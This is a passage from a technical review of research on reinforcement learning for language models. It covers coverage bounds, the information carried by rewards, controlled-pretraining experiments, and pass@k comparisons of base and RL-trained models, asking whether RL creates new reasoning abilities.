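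### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, come closer to RL itself. They compare the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi^*$, the best policy after a penalty for drifting from the base model, and define a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

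If the best policy gives some response half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, $C$ is at least 500,000. In the worst case, any algorithm must either check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples from the model of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $d$ is the number of features that describe a response. The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which the algorithm has to find. The algorithm can keep sampling the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ samples, or try parameter settings blindly until one makes the response likely, which accounts for the term with $d$. The middle term appears because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model anyway.

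Poor coverage increases the computation needed, but not necessarily the feedback. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that samples the base model heavily and, while building its initial dataset, checks rewards only when a pair of responses differs in a way it has not yet explored. The number of reward checks then depends on $d$ and the desired accuracy, but not on a power of $C$. This matters when each check requires a person or a slow experiment. The result applies to models that adjust a weighted sum of fixed features, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network, whereas real training can also change the features.

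Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a similar simplified model, with one correct response per prompt. If the base model gives that response with probability at least $\alpha$, RL can reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks of about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the margin by which a correct token can outscore a wrong one. If the base model is no better than random on a response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, then $1/\alpha$ is $V^H$, and the cost grows exponentially with length. They prove that no algorithm limited to pass-or-fail rewards can avoid this in the worst case. RL can therefore make the model reliable on prompts it sometimes gets right, but may need an impractical number of checks on the rest.

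### How much a reward can teach

A second argument for a good starting model counts information instead of attempts. A pass-or-fail result carries at most

$$I(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits when the chance of success is $p$, because a result that one could have predicted teaches little. Being shown the right answer, as in supervised training, carries $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
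|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

The last row agrees with the search arithmetic. Picking out one response in a million takes about 20 bits, so at 0.00002 bits per attempt it takes roughly a million attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also provides little information per token because attempts are long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that text supplies up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 for most of it. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit, while the same length of text supplies about 30,000. For agents on tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger. Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise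 the limits for RL, and that some bits are worth more than others. Much of the information in text is about details of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

This last point may explain why RL on language models works as well as it does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates. It suggests this is because nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task, while most of the information in text is irrelevant to it. A pretrained model may need only a few bits of relevant information to become good at a task. Learning a language from nothing takes vastly more, so the essay still concludes that RL works only on a strong base model.

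Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment that fits this account. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. This shows that the change was small enough to fit in a tiny fraction of the parameters, though it doesn't measure how much the model learned.

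Patel raised the bandwidth problem with Sutton, asking how a person in a new job could learn so much if the only signal were a distant reward. Sutton replied, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." If a coding agent with the kind of world model Sutton describes runs a program and reads 1,000 tokens of output, it could learn thousands of bits from predicting that output, even if the task fails. The one-bit ceiling therefore applies to training on rewards alone, as in the usual RL on language models, and not to every agent that learns from experience.

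Sutton's reply weakens the case for human text more than the case for prediction, since the extra information comes from predicting observations. It also solves only part of the search problem, because an agent has to act well enough to reach situations it can learn from. An agent that types random characters into a computer will mostly see the same error message and will soon learn nothing more from it.

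### Other ways to get a first success

The theorems depend only on how much probability a model gives to good responses, so that probability could come from a curriculum as well as from pretraining on human text. In the 20-step task at 50% per step, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, but a four-step piece succeeds once in 16. If practice on such pieces raised every step to 90%, the full task would succeed about once in eight attempts. Han and colleagues' plan to begin with synthetic tasks and a small vocabulary relies on the same effect. Such a curriculum requires someone to find pieces that a program can check and that teach skills that carry over to the whole task.

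In games, self-play automatically keeps the chance of reward high enough to learn from, because a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time however badly it plays. Many tasks have no opponent, though, and a proof has to be correct, not just better than a weak opponent's attempt.

Denser rewards shorten the search the most. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that if a checker reports after each token whether the response is still correct, the worst-case number of checks grows with $H \times V$ instead of $V^H$. For 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000, that replaces about $10^{46}$ checks with 400,000. But such a checker must already recognise every correct beginning, so it contains most of the solution. A learned value function could provide a rougher signal without that knowledge, but if reward comes only at the end, it can't provide a useful one until some attempt succeeds.

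## Experiments on small models with controlled pretraining

The theorems on coverage imply that RL needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, but they don't specify what the pretraining data must contain to produce one. Commercial language models are poorly suited to answering this question because their pretraining corpora are enormous and mostly unpublished. When one of these models solves a new kind of problem after RL, nobody can rule out that its pretraining data included something similar. Several groups have therefore trained small models on data they chose themselves, so that they know what each model saw before RL and can repeat the experiment after changing one part of the data.

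### Problems just beyond the pretrained range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on arithmetic word problems that a program generated. For example, suppose one zoo has 4 elephants and twice as many bears, and a second zoo has 3 more animals than the first. Finding the number of animals in the second zoo takes three operations: 4 × 2, 4 + 8 and 12 + 3. The program set the number of operations and the story separately, so the same calculation could appear as a problem about teachers and schools.

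Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

On problems with 2–10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the training range. The base model could already solve nearly all these problems within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range, which the base model sometimes solved, and on problems with 15–20 operations, which it almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pretrained range.

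Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend training on problems that a model fails at first but solves within many attempts, and choosing new ones as it improves. They also think this range explains why Yue and colleagues saw no gains at large $k$ on standard mathematics and coding tests, which pretraining covers heavily.

A model's pass@128 can rise without the model learning a new kind of step, because making familiar steps more reliable can let it solve long problems for the first time. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% would lift pass@128 from about 10% to nearly 100%. Whether this counts as sharpening depends on whether we consider the individual steps or the whole solution.

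A second experiment tested transfer to a new setting. Pretraining contained problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another, and the researchers varied how common the second setting was. RL then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations. RL failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Correct solutions to easier problems mostly copied structures from the familiar setting, while those to harder problems more often had new structures.

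The 1% threshold may not apply to ordinary corpora. One per cent of the experiment's 10 billion tokens is 100 million, so the threshold could depend on the share of tokens or on their number. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 100 million tokens on a subject would be only 0.001% of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared RL with mid-training on the same 11–14 operation problems, at equal compute. They estimate that one RL problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, uses about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of ordinary training. Spending most of the budget on mid-training and a fifth on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. On problems with 15–20 operations, spending most of the budget on RL after some mid-training worked better. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

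### Starting RL early in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models only on the kind of problem they tested. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used more realistic text. They pretrained a model of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, code and mathematics, with mathematics making up about a fifth. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and trained copies of each with RL, with SFT, or with SFT followed by RL. The RL runs used only the final answers to mathematics problems, and the SFT runs used worked solutions.

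RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the amount usually considered efficient for a model of this size. The base checkpoint had eight worked examples in its prompt and the RL-trained model had none, so unfamiliarity with the answer format is unlikely to explain the gap. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL.

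The 18% comes from a favourable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems rose only to 10%, which the model could earn just by formatting its answers correctly. Its GSM8K pass@1 barely changed and its pass@32 fell. The failure was not visible in the training reward, which looked almost the same as in the successful run. By 10 billion tokens this problem had disappeared.

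Bansal and colleagues also found that the effect of RL on the range of solved problems depended on whether SFT came first. Applied directly to a checkpoint, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which is the sharpening pattern. They suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so there were few new ones left to find through RL.

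This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it appears, because 32 attempts are not many. If a model solved every problem 2% of the time, its pass@32 would be 48%. Raising the success rate to 18% would lift pass@32 to 99.8%, even though the model could already solve every problem before RL. SFT also widened the range more than RL did when it used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, instead of one. A varied set of worked examples, if available, can therefore replace some of the exploration that RL does.

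On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone still improved the model but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model started from a higher score than the 1-billion-parameter model but did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL. In a separate test, runs that sampled 5 and 64 attempts per problem ended at similar scores.

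RL's one clear advantage over SFT was that it preserved abilities outside mathematics. On six tests of those abilities, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left it almost unchanged. The researchers then averaged an RL update and an SFT update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method limited to one worked solution per problem. It preserved the other abilities too, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

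### Learning to combine known skills

To test whether RL can teach something new, researchers need a skill that the model certainly lacks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used combinations of invented functions. They didn't control the model's pretraining, because they started with an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But they wrote 25 functions on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not have learned the names' meanings in pretraining.

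Suppose $g$ removes repeated neighbouring letters and $f$ reverses a string. Then $g$ turns "tiheass" into "tiheas", and $f(g(x))$ is "saehit". The researchers first taught the model each function separately, using rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model samples attempts and trains on the correct ones. They then hid the definitions and trained it further with RL or more RFT. For the test, they combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage:

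| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by RL on pairs of functions had never been trained on problems with three. A model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs had a lead on five-function problems that grew from 4 percentage points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1,024. Sharpening alone would normally shrink the lead as the number of attempts grows.

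Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In a model that had already learned basic Countdown skills, RL on string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model without those skills failed completely. The habit of combining steps thus transferred to a new task only when the model already knew the steps that task required.

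Two features of the experiment weaken its conclusion. First, Yuan and colleagues treat RFT as next-token prediction, but repeated RFT also trains the model on its own successful attempts, so the experiment compares a crude form of RL with a better one. Second, before RL on pairs of functions, more than half of the model's failures on combinations of three came from evaluating a single function and ignoring the rest. Llama's pretraining data probably included many nested functions, so the first stage of training may have taught the model to make this error, which RL then corrected.

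Later experiments give conflicting results on whether RL can teach composition without prior examples of it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned two kinds of algebra problem and then practised chains of three to five by RL. It improved substantially if SFT had included some two-part chains, but otherwise not at all. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs. They found that SFT taught the models to compose and that RL maintained this ability without adding depth. SFT worked with a handful of examples that the model could not solve by a shortcut, but not with ten times as many that allowed shortcuts.

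Studies agree more that practising skills one at a time is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed at problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills improves combined tasks less reliably.

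In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an invented task and fully controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used RL to reward it only for the right final string. RL first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into one valid step and reuse these shortcuts. After RL, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With RFT, the model improved quickly at first but then stalled because it produced many invalid shortcuts.

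Changing the pretraining showed that the shortcuts appeared only if pretraining had organised the rules into procedures that RL could compress. Knowing the individual rules was not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-4B, an existing model, simplified logic circuits. After RL, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before RL. This is among the best evidence that RL can build procedures a model did not effectively have, though it builds them from parts that pretraining supplied.

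### Amplification, composition and acquisition

Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the starting model can do. The proposed framework measures how reliably the model carries out each step in isolation and how often it produces a complete solution. In the amplification regime, both measurements are high, and RL makes existing solutions more frequent. In the composition-limited regime, the model can do every step but rarely combines them. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model cannot do some of the steps and probably needs more supervised training or mid-training before RL.

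The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 41592 gives 15924 and then 45924. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three existing small models different amounts of supervised training, then applied the same RL procedure to each. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL:

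| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but before RL none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from RL. A hundred worked combinations were enough to change this. For Qwen3-1.7B, RL after 100 combinations raised pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so RL made more problems solvable within 64 attempts. After 300 combinations, pass@64 was already 89% before RL, and most of the gain from RL was in pass@1, as expected in the amplification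 regime.

Gemma improved without any worked combinations, but this is consistent with the need for a first success. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. Testing on 150 problems did not detect successes this rare, so a measured success rate of zero does not prove that RL will fail.

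The second row of the table fits the framework poorly. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations could use G inside a combination, but they almost always failed to apply G alone. Testing the steps separately would have placed these models in the acquisition-limited regime, yet RL worked. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring the steps predicts anything more than the rate of complete solutions does. The rate of complete solutions on the training problems seems more useful for deciding whether to start RL.

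### RL as a pretraining objective

The experiments so far kept pretraining and RL separate. Dong and colleagues' *Reinforcement Pre-Training* combined them by rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token, but its reward was simply right or wrong. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, introduced a graded reward. Before predicting the next token $x_t$, the model writes a thought $c_t$, which is a passage of reasoning, and receives

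$$r(c_t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid \text{text so far},\ c_t)}{P_{\text{baseline}}(x_t \mid \text{text so far})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token after the thought. The denominator is the probability that a baseline gives to the same token without a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. If the thought lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

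The baseline is a slowly moving average of the model's own parameters. After each step, each baseline parameter is set to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. A frozen baseline would soon be out of date, while one with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. The update compares several thoughts for the same token, much as GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt.

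On average, the reward equals how much the thought reduces prediction loss. RLP therefore has the same aim as pretraining, but it trains the model to think in ways that help prediction. It needs no answer key or checker, because any document supplies the next token.

Thinking before a prediction is expensive. In the main comparison, RLP on 170 million tokens of text used as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. Hatamizadeh and colleagues continued the training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an existing base model, and compared average scores on mathematics and science tests:

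| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2% |
| Ordinary pretraining, same text budget | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, same compute | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

RLP also beat Dong and colleagues' method at equal compute, 42.9% to 35.7%. RLP worked on both ordinary web pages and collections of reasoning problems.

Much of RLP's advantage disappeared after further training. The researchers took a 12-billion-parameter model pretrained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP for another 250 million. It scored 61.3%, against 42.8% for the same model after ordinary pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. After both went through the same SFT and RL, they scored 68.1% and 65.3%. The lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so the usual later stages also provide most of what RLP added early.

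These results also depend on the extensive ordinary pretraining both models had before RLP began. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers boost LLMs reasoning skills by getting them to think* that the method "wouldn't replace large-scale pretraining".

Later versions train the model to predict longer passages. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting the next segment of a text. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it reports gains of 4.6% from continued pretraining and 3.4% after later training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a similar method in mid-training. A teacher model inserts thoughts into text, the model learns from that text, and RL then refines the model's own thoughts about what comes next. Both methods add RL to a model already trained on next-token prediction, so neither tests Han and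 colleagues' proposal to begin with RL.

### Small models and checkable problems

Bansal and colleagues controlled the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and they describe the behaviour of frontier models as an open question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) partly answers this by fitting a formula to the combined effects of pretraining and RL. More pretraining data made reward grow faster with RL compute, and model size had a weaker effect, which agrees with the results on MATH. The formula also implies that the best share of compute for RL grows with the total budget, but the researchers extrapolated this result to large budgets without training the models.

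The tasks are also narrow. Most are arithmetic, string manipulation or school mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately and the researchers know which steps a solution needs. Qu points out that outside such tasks, a problem may have many valid solutions that divide into different steps. RLP doesn't need a checker, but its tests were still mathematics and science questions. None of these experiments measured whether a model could manage a long project or learn an unfamiliar job.

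These experiments also provide little evidence about RL without pretraining. In the closest case, Zhang and colleagues' model failed to transfer to a setting absent from its pretraining, but even that model had learned arithmetic from 10 billion tokens. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could teach both the basic skills and how to combine them without supervised training. They expect it to be inefficient, because a model exploring at random would rarely discover a complex basic skill.

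## Comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning

Most of the small-model experiments controlled what a model learned before RL, but they relied on narrow tasks. Researchers also test models that people already use. They sample a published base model and a version of it trained with RL many times on the same problems, and check whether the RL version solves any that the base model cannot. They don't need to know what the pretraining data contained, because both versions learned from it.

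### Base models catch up when given many attempts

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. In mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each against a version trained with the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm GRPO. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six tests. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and visual mathematics problems.

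They also tracked Qwen2.5-7B through a longer GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

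The individual problems each model solved show the same pattern as these averages. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

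A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can add new reasoning patterns, while current RL does not. But R1's solutions were themselves a product of RL.

### Why RL loses problems

A falling pass@256 does not prove that a model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why standard RL tends to produce such losses. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is

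$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 0.999999999999999$$

More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise the model's pass@256 on it, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of problems for 20 epochs, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

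They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO would learn nothing from eight failed attempts, but their method gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, so it can make those attempts less likely. They also found that ordinary RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable that the base model could solve.

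*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces much of the loss of solution coverage to the start of a solution. On the number puzzle Countdown, RL made models avoid some opening moves, even though they could still complete solutions that began with them. Changes aimed at the opening restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering pass@1, so better training could avoid at least some of the narrowing.

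### Prolonged training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. In a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), Nvidia researchers argued that it could. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the Nvidia researchers reported that their model kept finding new solutions to some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

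*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another Nvidia report on prolonged training, describes the method. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on R1's outputs. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model from deteriorating, the researchers penalised drift from a reference model and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained.

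Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming, and scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8%. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker and so failed even simple arithmetic. On harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which the report attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

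*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the ProRL model with their starting model, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Across 3,404 questions, the later version solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

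The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the earlier ProRL version solved 96% of questions in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% against 40%. On three other puzzles, it still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

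Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then nearly half the time only one of two separate sets of 8,192 attempts will include a solution. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance between 48 gains and 175 losses is probably real. Chance could still account for some of the gains.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either RL or SFT on the same problems. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, while the RL model solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, the RL model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67%. SFT provided worked solutions to learn from, so the model did not have to find them by trial and error.

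Developers have used this kind of evidence to decide whether to train for longer. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL version solved 19, so the developers cancelled a planned longer run. They acknowledge that they never tried ProRL's recipe. ProRL's run used about a ninth of the GPU hours that Lambert reports for R1, so it does not show what much larger RL runs do.

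### Problems the base model missed 1,024 times

On standard tests, base models solve so many problems within 1,024 attempts that RL can add few new ones. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore built a test from problems that models had failed. They started with 53,682 problems, removed those with ambiguous answers, and kept only those whose official answers a stronger model confirmed. The final set has 181 high-school competition problems, each of which at least one of the tested models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The median difficulty rating was 4 out of 10, so people would not find most of them exceptionally hard.

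For each pair of models, the researchers took the problems that the base model had missed and gave the further-trained version 1,024 attempts:

| Further-trained model | Training | Problems the base model missed | Share then solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL version 1, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL version 2, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | RL | 99 | 21% |
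| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Even the modest RL gains may overstate what the models learned. Suppose the starting model's success rate on each problem was one in 10,000. It would usually fail 1,024 times in a row, but a second set of 1,024 attempts would solve about 10% of the problems without any RL. Comparing the RL version with a second run of the starting model would show how much of the gain came from RL.

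Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the comparison with the distilled models is not like-for-like, because their base models and training differed. The result still suggests that small models can learn to solve many of these problems when a stronger teacher shows them how. The researchers therefore attribute RL's weak results more to poor exploration than to any inability of the base models to learn. This agrees with the small-model finding that RL helps most on problems a model already solves occasionally.

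### Borrowing a few of the RL model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes in the model produced the gain, since counting solved problems does not reveal them. They studied Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained by GRPO. RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They first tried to reproduce the gain without RL, using a method called power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025. It makes the base model's likely responses even likelier by sampling from

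$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^4$$

Power sampling literally sharpens the model's distribution over responses. If one response is twice as probable as another, power sampling makes it 16 times as probable. This helps only if correct responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones. On MATH-500, an easier test, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On the 2025 AIME, it raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but taking the most likely token at every step gave 13.3%. It brought no gain on the 2024 AIME. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the sampling procedure, rather than sharpening itself, may explain some of the failure.

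Zhang and colleagues then ran both models together. Wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the RL model's choice, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average response of 6,200, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain. They also tried simpler changes to the base model:

| Method | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
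|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Starting every response with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starting with "Alright", then using the base model's top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Using the RL model's choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL model usually begins its responses with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. Its responses often use "Wait" before a check, but inserting the word mechanically more than halved accuracy. Most of the gain came from particular choices at particular points, including many ordinary changes of wording.

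These results count against the idea that RL only strengthens the base model's existing preferences, because at the decisive points RL replaces the base model's first choice with another. They fit better with the elicitation theory, since the base model can write the other 96% of a successful response. Early choices also affect the rest of the response. The combined system's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's, although the base model wrote most of the tokens.

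With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the combined system solved 67.5%. The combined system's lead was statistically significant over the RL model but not over the base model. The RL model had therefore learned choices that could help solve more problems. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result does not prove RL created reasoning the base model could never produce.

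### Changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effects of RL in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into features people can often interpret. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short RL run mainly strengthened features linked to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and mathematical formatting.

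Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Adding the strengthened features directly to the original model raised it to 19.2%. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored formatting, so most of the measured gain came from using the required format. But 2,000 more training steps raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests some improvement in reasoning.

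In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token and the RL version got right. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

RL therefore made existing solutions more reliable in all 29 cases. This is a weak test of whether RL can teach anything new, because the base model already solved these problems almost a quarter of the time.

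*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning features that were undetectable early in RL and clearly present by the end. This is evidence that RL adds abilities beyond those learned in pretraining, but it does not settle whether RL makes new problems solvable, because the base model may have occasionally solved the same problems without those features.

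### What pass@k leaves out

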